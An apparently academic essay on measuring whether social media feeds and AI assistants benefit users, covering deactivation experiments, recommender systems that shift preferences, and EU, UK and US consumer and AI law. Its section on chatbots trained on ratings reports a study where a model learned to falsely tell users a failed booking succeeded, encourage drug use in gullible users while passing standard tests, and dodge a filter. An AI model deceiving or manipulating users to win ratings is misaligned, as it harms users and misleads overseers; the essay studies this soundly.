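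*Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) used this and similar methods with 19,923 American users. On average, people wanted $101 to leave Facebook for a month, $91 for Instagram, $87 for LinkedIn and $78 for X. Direct connections to other people accounted for about 24% of Facebook's value and 8% of X's.

These prices are rough, partly because people tend to ask more for something they already have than they would pay to get it, as in the experiments with coffee mugs. Prices also vary between groups. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. Instagram users wanted an average of $47 to leave for four weeks, about half of Aral's figure, and TikTok users wanted $55. But all the averages are well above zero, so by this measure the services are good for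 their users.

### How people feel after leaving

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm election. A much larger study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), reports two experiments from before the 2020 presidential election. One group could earn $150 by staying away for six weeks, and the other could earn $25 by staying away for only the first week. Both groups therefore knew they were in a deactivation study, which makes it less likely that they differed only because one was trying to please the researchers.

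| Service and year | People | Time away | Change in reported well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,637 | Four weeks | +0.09 standard deviations |
| Facebook, 2020 | 17,802 | Six weeks, compared with one | +0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 13,480 | Six weeks, compared with one | +0.041 |

The effects are small. In 2020, leaving Facebook would have moved a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. That gain was about 22% of what the average psychological intervention achieves, and the gain from leaving Instagram was about 15%. The Instagram result could be chance, given how many outcomes the researchers tested. The Instagram effect was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

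Most people who left one feed went to another. Phone records from the 2020 study show that leaving Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram cut its use by 20 minutes and had no clear effect on the total. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about life without any feeds. The group that stayed away longer also expected $125 more, which may have improved their mood slightly.

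The 2020 study included only people who would leave Facebook for $25 a week, or about $108 a month. That is close to the average price in Aral's survey, so the study probably excluded many of the people who value Facebook most, who might feel worse if they left.

Besides the change in their mood, people who left Facebook in the 2018 experiment spent more time with family and friends and became less politically polarised, but they also knew less about the news and watched more television alone. An assessor using a list of what is good for people would have to count both the gains and the losses.

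### The price after a break

In the 2018 experiment, people who spent four weeks off Facebook also valued it less afterwards and used it less. Allcott and colleagues conclude that ordinary measures may overstate how much users benefit.

The benefit may be smaller than it looks and still exist. If a break reduced the $101 price by a fifth, for example, Facebook would still be worth about $81 a month to the average user. It would count as a harm only if people were willing to pay to stay away after the break.

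A lower price has at least three possible explanations. People may have found that they missed Facebook less than they expected, which is a change in belief. Their habit may have faded. Or they may have developed other tastes, perhaps for evenings with friends. The price alone can't distinguish between these, but another experiment measured habit directly.

### Separating habit from self-control

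Something is habit-forming if using it more today makes a person use it more later. A self-control problem is a gap between how much a person plans to use something and how much they use it when the time comes. Someone who plays the guitar every night may have a strong habit but no self-control problem.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that measured the two separately. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

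To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. About a fifth of the reduction had therefore lasted without payment, as we would expect if the apps are habit-forming.

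To measure self-control, the experiment let some participants set daily time limits that were hard to override. Such limits are useful only to people who don't always stick to their plans. Of the participants who could set limits, 89% did so, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. People were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) combines these results in a model and estimates that people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. Habit makes the problem worse, because giving in tonight makes it harder to resist tomorrow. The paper also finds that people pay little attention to habit formation and only partly recognise their self-control problems. This may be one reason the limits cut use by only 16%, since people who underestimate the problem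 will set limits that are too loose.

The estimated loss from this overuse is $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about 27 cents for each hour of overuse. The loss is small because people still get some value from most of those hours. At $101 a month, three weeks of Facebook alone are worth about $70, so self-control problems remove only a small part of the benefit. But these problems affect people very unevenly, adding less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

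### When people would rather leave together

So far, every price has been for one user leaving while everyone else stays. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked students about leaving together. In the table, a positive figure is the average payment users wanted, and a negative figure is the average amount they would have paid to make it happen.

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
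| The student leaves and others stay | +$55 | +$47 |
| The student leaves, and researchers also ask the other participants to leave | +$39 | +$37 |
| All participants on campus leave, including the student | −$24 | −$6 |

The drop from the first row to the second is unsurprising, since a social network is less useful with fewer people on it. The third row is negative because it compares using Instagram with being on a campus where nobody uses it, while the first row compares using Instagram with being the only one left out.

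Suppose every student is like the average Instagram user, and call life on a campus without Instagram zero. Using Instagram along with everyone else is then worth −$6. Leaving alone would make a student $47 worse off than that, so being the only one left out is worth

$$-6-47=-53.$$

Each student gains $47 by staying, so nobody leaves on their own, even though each would be $6 better off if everyone left. Being the only one left out of TikTok is worth −$79. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Such a trap can form gradually. The first people to join really like the service, but as it grows, staying away becomes more unpleasant, and eventually people join who wish it didn't exist.

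The outcome isn't Pareto efficient, even by the students' current preferences, because they would all be better off if they left the platform together. This is true even though nobody in the example is weak-willed or misinformed, and nobody's tastes have changed. The first welfare theorem doesn't apply because each user harms non-users in a way that market prices don't reflect, as with the smoky factory.

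Real students differ, so the service isn't a loss to all of them. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave, but many others would lose something they value. Among students who didn't use the services, 83% would pay for everyone to leave TikTok and 56% would pay for everyone to leave Instagram.

Several checks support the result. Only 5% of students wanted to live in a world without map apps, so they weren't simply hostile to technology. Among users who wished the service gone, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, given by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. An earlier draft, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), reports that students thought the joint Instagram deactivation had about a 45% chance of happening, which is high enough for most to take the question seriously.

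One check is less reassuring. When the researchers asked users directly whether they would prefer a world without the service, 57% said yes for Instagram but only 33% for TikTok. Judging by these answers, Instagram seems to be the worse trap, the opposite of the ranking based on prices. Students may welcome a month's break from TikTok together without wanting it to disappear for good.

A company can also gain users by making it worse to stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues give the examples of TikTok hiding comments and X blocking full threads for people without an account. Such features make the service harder to refuse, which counts against the preference they help to produce, even though they are in plain view and needn't weaken anyone's reasoning.

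### Four verdicts on the same services

In the next table, a positive figure means the service is good for its users by that measure. The well-being figures have the opposite sign from the effects of leaving the service.

| Yardstick | Facebook | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of leaving alone, before a break | +$101 a month | +$91 a month (students: +$47) | Students: +$55 |
| Price of leaving alone, after a break | Lower, but still positive | No figure | No figure |
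| Reported well-being | −0.060 | −0.041, possibly chance | No figure |
| Price of everyone leaving | No figure | Students: −$6 | Students: −$24 |

The prices before and after a break differ in size but not in direction. Habit probably explains part of the gap, and what people learned while away may explain more of it. This is the only conflict in the table that might come from changed tastes. Habit is a mild form of taste change, since past use increases the desire for more. But nobody has shown that a lasting change in taste contributed to the gap.

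The conflict between students' answers about leaving alone and leaving together comes mainly from social pressure. Changed tastes can't explain it, because the same students gave both answers in the same survey. Self-control problems are also an unlikely explanation, because leaving either way would remove the temptation to scroll.

The conflict between prices and well-being is harder to explain. Self-control problems explain only a little of it, because the estimated loss from them is small. People may also care about things that questions about happiness, depression and anxiety don't cover, such as hearing the news or seeing a cousin's wedding photos. In that case, Facebook could be worth $101 to someone even if it slightly lowers their mood.

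Social pressure makes this conflict harder to explain. If the students' prices accurately reflect how bad it is to be the only one left out, people who leave alone should feel worse, yet people in the deactivation experiments felt slightly better. Students may suffer more from being left out than the adults in those experiments did. But Bursztyn and colleagues raise the possibility that students overestimate how bad it will be. Their fear would then rest on a false belief, and staying would be worth less under the informed-preference standard. A researcher could test this by asking students to name a price for leaving, having some of them leave alone for a month, and then asking how left out they felt and what price they would now want.

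For a typical adult, these results don't support giving up Facebook altogether, but they do support offering a time limit to anyone who wants one. For American students, they moderately support the view that TikTok makes campus life worse on average. The Instagram figure is too close to zero to show whether Instagram does the same. Either figure would be hard to use to justify a ban, because so many students want to keep the services, but a company couldn't use the $47 or the $55 to show that it had made students better off.

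All four yardsticks would miss a permanent change in taste that feeds caused years ago. A month away from Facebook doesn't restore the tastes someone had before joining in 2009, and people give every price and mood rating after any such change has happened. To look for one, researchers would need to follow new users from before they joined and randomly assign some of them to join later.

### Repeating the assessment for AI assistants

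The same steps work for other products, and researchers have carried out some of them for chatbots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

Two weeks away reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and people saw others in person more often. It had no clear effect on their emotional state or on how long they worked. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to a chatbot. Two weeks after the experiment, those who had stayed away longer were still less lonely. They also said they were using AI less, but the usage records some of them shared showed no clear difference, so an assessor shouldn't rely on people's reports of their own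 use.

The assessment still lacks the lowest payment each person would accept to leave. Everyone in the study had agreed to leave for $40 a week, so $40 is an upper limit for these participants, but it isn't an average for users in general. An assessor would need to ask each person for their lowest price before and after the break.

The collective question may matter more for AI assistants than for feeds. When someone asks a chatbot for help instead of a colleague, both people lose a conversation, and the experiment mostly measured the loss to only one of them. An assessor could ask everyone in an office how much they would need to be paid, or would pay, for the whole office to go without AI for two weeks. Some would want a large payment because their work would take longer. Others might be happy to pay if they use AI mainly to keep up with colleagues who use it.

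## Designing systems that gain nothing from changing their users

Deactivation experiments test services that people already use. Before releasing a new service, designers could ask whether the score it is trained to raise goes up when its users change. If it does, training can produce software that changes people without anyone intending it, because users who are easier to please click more or give better ratings.

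*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two ways for a news recommender to predict clicks more accurately. It can get better at predicting, or its readers can become more predictable, either because unpredictable readers leave or because those who stay develop narrower interests. Scoring the recommender on accuracy rewards all of these changes equally.

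### How a recommender learns to change its users

Suppose a news app shows a left-leaning reader 30 articles in a row. She clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. The company uses reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to earn the highest total score over many steps. Each click scores one point.

1. The app starts by trying out different sequences of articles on many readers.
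2. Some left-leaning readers happen to get eight right-wing articles early on. Suppose these annoy them so much that they then click on 70% of left-wing articles.
3. That sequence earns 0.8 clicks from the eight right-wing articles and 15.4 from 22 left-wing ones, or 16.2 in total. Thirty left-wing articles would have earned 12.
4. Training makes the higher-scoring sequence more common. Eventually the app routinely annoys left-leaning readers before showing them what they agree with.

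The app needs no concept of annoyance for this, only a record of which sequences earned more clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. The starting click rates above come from their simulation, in which the trained recommender used much the same strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of a session finding out which side a reader was on, the second quarter mostly showing articles from the other side, and the rest showing articles from the reader's own side. It did this to left-wing and right-wing readers, including types that were not in its training, but not to centrists, whose clicking it couldn't change.

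"User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems" defines a recommender as exploiting user tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if its choices had not affected users' preferences. This definition usefully distinguishes exploiting an influence from merely having one, but researchers can switch the influence off and compare the results only in a simulation.

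The simulation shows that the incentive can exist, but not that real apps act on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation into their simulated readers, based on studies in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's own. They also chose a learning method that is certain to find the best strategy with enough training, a guarantee that no company with millions of articles can count on. A cruder recommender, which picked articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most-clicked source, got about as many clicks. The researchers find it worrying that training still led to tampering, but the comparison is not quite fair because the random articles also polarised some readers.

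An obvious remedy is to train the system on a myopic objective, which here counts only the next click. Krueger and colleagues tested how reliable this is with a simple game. In each round, a program can gain half a point now but lose a full point in the next round. A program trained only on the current round should always take the half point, and with ordinary training, programs nearly always learned to. But when the researchers trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, the programs often passed up the half point. Programs that happened to pass it up ended with higher scores and so were copied, even though none had learned to plan.

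Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a feed for a month and keep the one with the most engagement. In a simulated news service, adding this kind of selection made predictions more accurate, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. One fix moved the programs between copies of the game so that none benefited from its own earlier sacrifices. It worked well in the game but not in the news service.

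### How a chatbot learns from ratings

A company can train a chatbot in a similar loop. The chatbot answers many users, some users rate the answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training makes the kinds of answers that were rated well more common. The company then releases the new version and collects more ratings. If lonely users give Nora's chatbot a thumbs-up for saying that their friends don't understand them, it will say so more often to people who seem lonely.

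In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran this loop on a small, safety-trained version of Meta's Llama, with other language models playing the users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement. When only 2% of the users were gullible, it learned to encourage those users and give the rest sound advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model.

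The remedies were disappointing. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's test scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

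These results support only part of the worry about Nora. They are better evidence that chatbots learn to exploit easily pleased users than that chatbots learn to make users easier to please. The therapy conversations were one reply long, so the chatbot couldn't gain from changing anyone over time, and it learned to find people who were already easy to please. A setting in which users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, came closer to testing whether chatbots learn to change users, because the chatbot's advice affected what users did and their later ratings depended on how it went. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became too unstable to show whether planning further ahead makes the problem worse.

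Ratings may also contribute less to flattery than many researchers have thought. Developers usually train a chatbot to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then to favour the answers that raters prefer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure flattery after each stage in three families of small open models. In all nine comparisons, the flattery score after imitation training was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised flattery in four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one family, the share of answers that sided with the user's opinion rose by 2 points during preference training and by another 12 during a final stage of training on problems with checkable answers.

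A developer who corrects only the ratings will therefore probably still have a flattering chatbot. But these models were trained on fixed datasets, and Yang and colleagues didn't test what happens when a company keeps retraining a chatbot on its own users' reactions. The example answers may also come from older chatbots that learned to flatter by being trained on ratings.

Human ratings reward agreement to some extent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that people prefer slightly more validating answers on average, though ties are common and the preference is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, software that predicts human ratings for use in training. Although developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave higher scores to answers with more potential to distort a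 user's beliefs or values. OpenAI has also withdrawn updates that made its chatbot too flattering. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train for well-being, takes this as a sign that the problem isn't rare.

### Predicting a shift and penalising it

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed that before releasing a new recommender, companies predict how it would change people's preferences and train it to avoid unwanted changes. The method has four steps.

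1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders offered each user and what the user chose.
2. Train a model to estimate each user's current preferences from that history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers check the estimates by whether they predict the next choice. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Theirs is that a user picks item $x$ from a menu with probability proportional to $s(x)\,e^{\beta\, x\cdot u}$, where $s(x)$ is the item's share of the menu, $x\cdot u$ is how well it fits the user's preferences $u$, and $\beta$ is how consistently the user picks what fits.
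3. Let the new recommender loose on simulated users. It offers a menu, the model predicts the choice and the resulting preferences, and the cycle repeats.
4. Score every chosen item by the preferences the user has by then ($u_t$), by those they started with ($u_0$), and by those they would have had with random recommendations ($u_t^{\text{random}}$). Train the recommender to maximise the total:

$$\sum_t \left( x_t\cdot u_t + x_t\cdot u_0 + x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{random}} \right).$$

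The last two terms penalize a recommender for moving people towards things they would not otherwise have liked. Random recommendations stand in for the no-AI baseline.

The researchers tested the method only on artificial users. Each user's taste was represented as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees, and a session lasted ten choices. Users chose more consistently when their tastes were near either of two other directions, so a recommender could earn more by moving them there. Users also gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected to be offered, as in the theory of chosen preferences by Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues. The table gives average scores per session.

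| Preferences used for scoring | Next choice only, no penalty | Plans ahead, no penalty | Next choice only, penalty | Plans ahead, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the recommender induced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| With random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The planning recommender without a penalty had the highest engagement, at 7.49, because it moved nearly everyone to the same part of the circle. Judged by the tastes users started with, their choices were worth about nothing (−0.08). The penalty raised that value to 6.21 but cut engagement by 30%, to 5.28. The recommender trained only on the next choice also moved users, though less, so removing the incentive to change users doesn't stop a system from changing them.

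The penalised planner had the highest total of the four, but it was trained to maximise that total, so this alone doesn't show that it was best for users. The useful finding is how much it gained, judged by users' older tastes, for a moderate loss of engagement.

These scores were calculated by assuming that the designer knows exactly how users change. Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders using a model that learned this from 7,500 recorded sessions. The penalty still worked, raising the true total from 3.36 to 15.52. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, predicting 15.15 for the penalised one and 7.17 for the other, but the second prediction was more than twice the true figure. The model was therefore less accurate about the recommender that changed people more, which is the one a safety check most needs to catch.

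To use this method with real users, a company would need several things that the simulation supplied. It would need a realistic rule for how preferences lead to choices, although the method worked reasonably well even when the rule was somewhat wrong. It would also need records from many different recommenders, since a model trained on data from only one can't reliably predict the effects of another. Real users, unlike the simulated ones, have beliefs about the world, which the company would have to separate from their tastes. Most of its users would also have spent years with its earlier recommenders, which might have partly shaped their "initial" tastes. Carroll and colleagues suggest using later choices to estimate what users wanted when they joined, but a company could check this method only against people it had followed from the start.

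Some of the data would be easy to get. Kalra's experiment with random feeds used the comparison the method needs. A company could predict what people given a random feed would later choose from a common menu, then check the prediction against their actual choices.

### Other designs and what they cost

A company could rank items by what people think of them later instead of by clicks. It might ask Ana the next morning which of last night's videos she was glad to have watched, then train the feed to predict her answers. Videos she watches out of habit and regrets would then rank lower. But few people answer such surveys, and those who do may differ from other users. Ana's judgments can also change with her tastes, so the feed could still score better by changing what she is glad to have watched.

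Outside raters are harder to influence in this way. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually has no information about the individual paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses. But the rater is a stranger to Nora and doesn't know what she needs.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on influence instead. If $\Delta_t$ is the distance at step $t$ between a person's expected preferences with the system and under some baseline, the system must satisfy

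$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_t \le \delta \text{ at every step}.$$

The first limit is meant to restrict the total change, but it adds up the gap at every step, so it counts the same change repeatedly. Suppose a music service raises a listener's taste for jazz by 2 points in January and has no further effect. The gap is still 2 points every month, so a budget of 24 runs out in December. The second limit is meant to restrict the speed of change, but it caps the size of the gap. If the cap is 10 points, the service can use all 10 in the first month. A speed limit would cap the increase in $\Delta_t$ from one step to the next.

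A company would also have to apply the limits to each person or to groups of similar people. The news app made left-wing readers more left-wing and right-wing readers more right-wing, so the average reader's politics might not have moved.

User controls, such as a chronological feed, a time limit or a button that clears the system's record of a person's tastes, leave more of the decision to users. Many people in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues set themselves time limits, which shows there is demand for such tools. But controls don't affect what the software gains from changing people, and a person whose tastes have changed may not want to use them. Given what happened on X, a reset also needs to cover the accounts someone follows.

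Finally, a company could occasionally switch personalisation off for a random group and see whether their choices drift back. This is the most direct check on all the other designs. It reduces engagement, as Kalra's experiment showed, so few companies will probably do it often unless the law requires it. Since a short break won't undo years of influence, a better comparison group would be a small share of new users who start without personalisation. The company should also avoid using these tests to choose between versions of its software, because repeated selection could favour versions that pass without being harmless, much as it favoured programs that seemed to plan ahead.

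### Teaching, therapy and the choice of baseline

People go to teachers and therapists partly to change, so a penalty on every shift in what people want would count against both. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some safe changes.

Removing a reward for changing people is different from rewarding software for keeping them the same. Krueger and colleagues make this distinction because they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Suppose a company trains an AI mathematics tutor on the results of an exam that someone else sets and marks. The tutor gains nothing by making the pupil easier to please. It may still gain by making mathematics enjoyable, since a pupil who enjoys it will practise more, but few people would object to that. A tutor trained on the pupil's ratings instead can get higher ratings by setting easy problems and praising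 the answers.

Therapy is a harder case because it has no exam to measure progress. A client could name goals at the start, such as sleeping through the night and seeing friends again, and the company could train the chatbot on progress towards those goals instead of on ratings or time spent talking. The goals may need to change as the client learns more about the problem. It would be better to change them in a review with a human therapist, or after a few weeks without the chatbot, than during a conversation with it.

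A different baseline can also allow welcome changes. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing an AI tutor with a human one, so that only influence exceeding a good teacher's counts towards the limit. It also acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone is already on course for addiction or violence. Choosing a baseline requires judging which changes are good, and people will disagree. For example, parents who want their child to love mathematics may choose a different baseline from the child, who would rather draw.

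A company that sets its own baseline can make almost any influence look small. If it compares each year's feed with the previous year's and allows a shift of 2 points, its users could move 20 points in ten years without the feed failing the test. The company should therefore commit to a baseline before it sees the results, publish it, and keep a group of users on it for as long as the service runs. For a feed, users could choose the baseline themselves when they join, before the feed can influence their choice. For a school's tutor, teachers, parents and older pupils could set it together, and someone other than the seller could measure the result.

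## What consumer and AI law can prevent

Few companies will limit their own influence over users unless the law makes them. Consumer law already forbids sellers to lie, hide important terms or bully people into buying. It is less clear whether the law forbids them to change what people want, because lawmakers wrote most of its tests for single purchases.

Three cases show how far the law reaches. A streaming service lets people join with one click but makes them go through several pages to cancel. A bookshop's chatbot recommends books that publishers pay to promote, without mentioning the payments or saying anything false about the books. Over a year, a video feed makes Ana fonder of scrolling, though it never misleads her and she can close her account in a minute.

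### The test in European and British law

The EU's main law on this is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under its general rule, a practice is unfair if it falls short of the care people can expect from an honest trader and is likely to materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer. A practice distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The directive's rules on misleading and aggressive selling also depend on comparing the consumer's decision with the one they would otherwise have made. The directive bans a list of other practices outright, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end, without requiring proof that they affect decisions.

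The UK kept this test after leaving the EU, and its version is now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine firms up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. Cochrane (2026) reports in *Direct consumer enforcement* that the authority has opened 20 investigations under these powers. Between April and October 2026, it settled seven cases and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines.

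The law firm Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) gives the standard description of the average consumer as "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", which suggests someone a chatbot could not easily mislead. The EU's Court of Justice qualified that description in *Compass Banca* (2024), a case about an Italian lender that offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The Italian authority thought customers might believe they needed the insurance to get the loan. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) notes that the Court called this practice "framing", a word psychologists normally use for a bias rather than a sales method.

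In Compass Banca, the EU Court of Justice accepted that the average consumer can have cognitive biases. But Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) explain in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* that an authority still has to establish that the practice materially distorted behaviour in the particular situation, not just that people in general are biased. They call the judgment a cautious update, which seems right, because it lets regulators use psychology only if they have evidence about the specific practice.

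### How many decisions a dark pattern changes

A randomised experiment can supply that evidence. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz 2019, published in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* in 2021) tested dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices they would not make if they saw their options clearly. In the first of two experiments, nearly 2,000 American adults answered questions about privacy and were then offered identity-theft protection that was free at first, then billed monthly. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged anyone and explained the deception at the end.

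One group saw a plain choice between accepting and declining. Another saw a mild dark pattern that marked acceptance as recommended and made declining take extra steps. A third saw an aggressive version that added screens about identity theft, which people couldn't skip for several seconds, and then a confusingly worded question. The table gives figures that Strahilevitz (2022) presented to California's privacy regulator.

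| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

These numbers fit the legal test closely because the first row estimates what people would otherwise have decided. Based on the last column, at least 14 of every 25 people who accepted under the mild design would not have accepted if given a plain choice. Under the aggressive design, the figure was at least 26 of every 37. Raising the monthly price from about $9 to about $39 made no clear difference to acceptance, so these people weren't just nearly indifferent about a cheap product. Some may not have noticed the price.

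Luguri and Strahilevitz found that the aggressive design made people angry but the mild one didn't. Competition will therefore do less to discourage mild dark patterns, since customers who aren't annoyed have little reason to leave. Less educated participants were also more susceptible to the mild design, and a rule based on the average consumer can easily fail to protect such people.

### European rules for platforms and AI

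Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't mention purchases, which makes it sound broader than consumer law, but it applies only to platforms and excludes anything that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers. A hidden cancel button, for example, is a commercial practice, so it usually comes under the directive instead.

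Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. Its first ban covers an AI system only if all of these hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
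4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets harm broadly enough to include psychological and financial harm. It tells authorities to consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, and accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques that nobody planned, for example by gaming human ratings. On this reading, a company couldn't defend itself merely by showing that its engineers never wrote an instruction to manipulate, though the guidelines don't bind courts.

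The significant-harm condition excludes most shopping. A chatbot that steers someone into a loan they can't afford may cause significant harm, but one that steers a reader to a slightly duller thriller does not, even if it steers a million others the same way.

A second ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Nora's loneliness doesn't qualify on its own, because the guidelines treat loneliness as something anyone may experience. They leave open whether exploiting it could break the first ban. A chatbot that says it will be lonely when she goes to bed may be using a manipulative technique, but an authority would have to link the technique to serious harm.

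### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The unfairness test is useful because it doesn't require a false statement, but a company can defend itself by contesting any of the test's three parts.

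Neither test depends on the term "dark pattern". Built In's *How Much Can We Regulate Dark Patterns?* describes the FTC's case against AMG Capital Management, a payday lender that used confusing terms and renewals that were hard to escape. A court found this deceptive without needing a new label. But in 2021 the Supreme Court held that the part of the FTC Act the agency had relied on did not let it recover customers' losses.

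The FTC had a stronger law to use against Amazon. Passed in 2010, it requires online subscription sellers to disclose the terms clearly before taking billing details, get informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The agency sued in 2023, alleging that Amazon had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made leaving difficult. Amazon's own staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

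The refunds show that this area of law works well when what people want stays the same. Someone who tried to cancel Prime and gave up had a plan that the design frustrated, and a payment can make up for some of the loss.

Under California's privacy law, agreement obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent. The law defines a dark pattern as an interface that has the substantial effect of subverting or impairing autonomy, decision-making or choice. States have also begun to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires them to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not human, both at the start and at least every three hours during continued use. California's chatbot law, in force since January 2026, has similar safeguards and also requires chatbots to remind minors to take breaks.

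These laws may prevent tragedies, but they would do little to change how Nora's preference formed. She already knows she is talking to software, and she would never see New York's three-hour reminder because she stops after two hours.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It is not yet law. Businesses are expected to have only 12 months to comply once it comes into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal would turn the 2005 directive into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. A related proposal would let the Commission enforce the rules itself in some cross-border cases, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

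Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface. It would also add a list of ten prohibited designs, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated requests to reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). The Commission could later extend the list. Technology companies object that EU law already covers these harms, as Peters (2026) argues on behalf of an industry association in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for a digital rights organisation, agrees that existing law often prohibits such designs, but points out that they spread anyway. A list is useful here because an authority can act on it without first measuring what people would otherwise have done.

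The proposal also covers people who are vulnerable because of temporary circumstances rather than who they are. The current directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the new wording adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal is less satisfied, arguing that exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure and that companies can infer such states from behaviour. On her view, Nora shouldn't have to show that her loneliness was grave.

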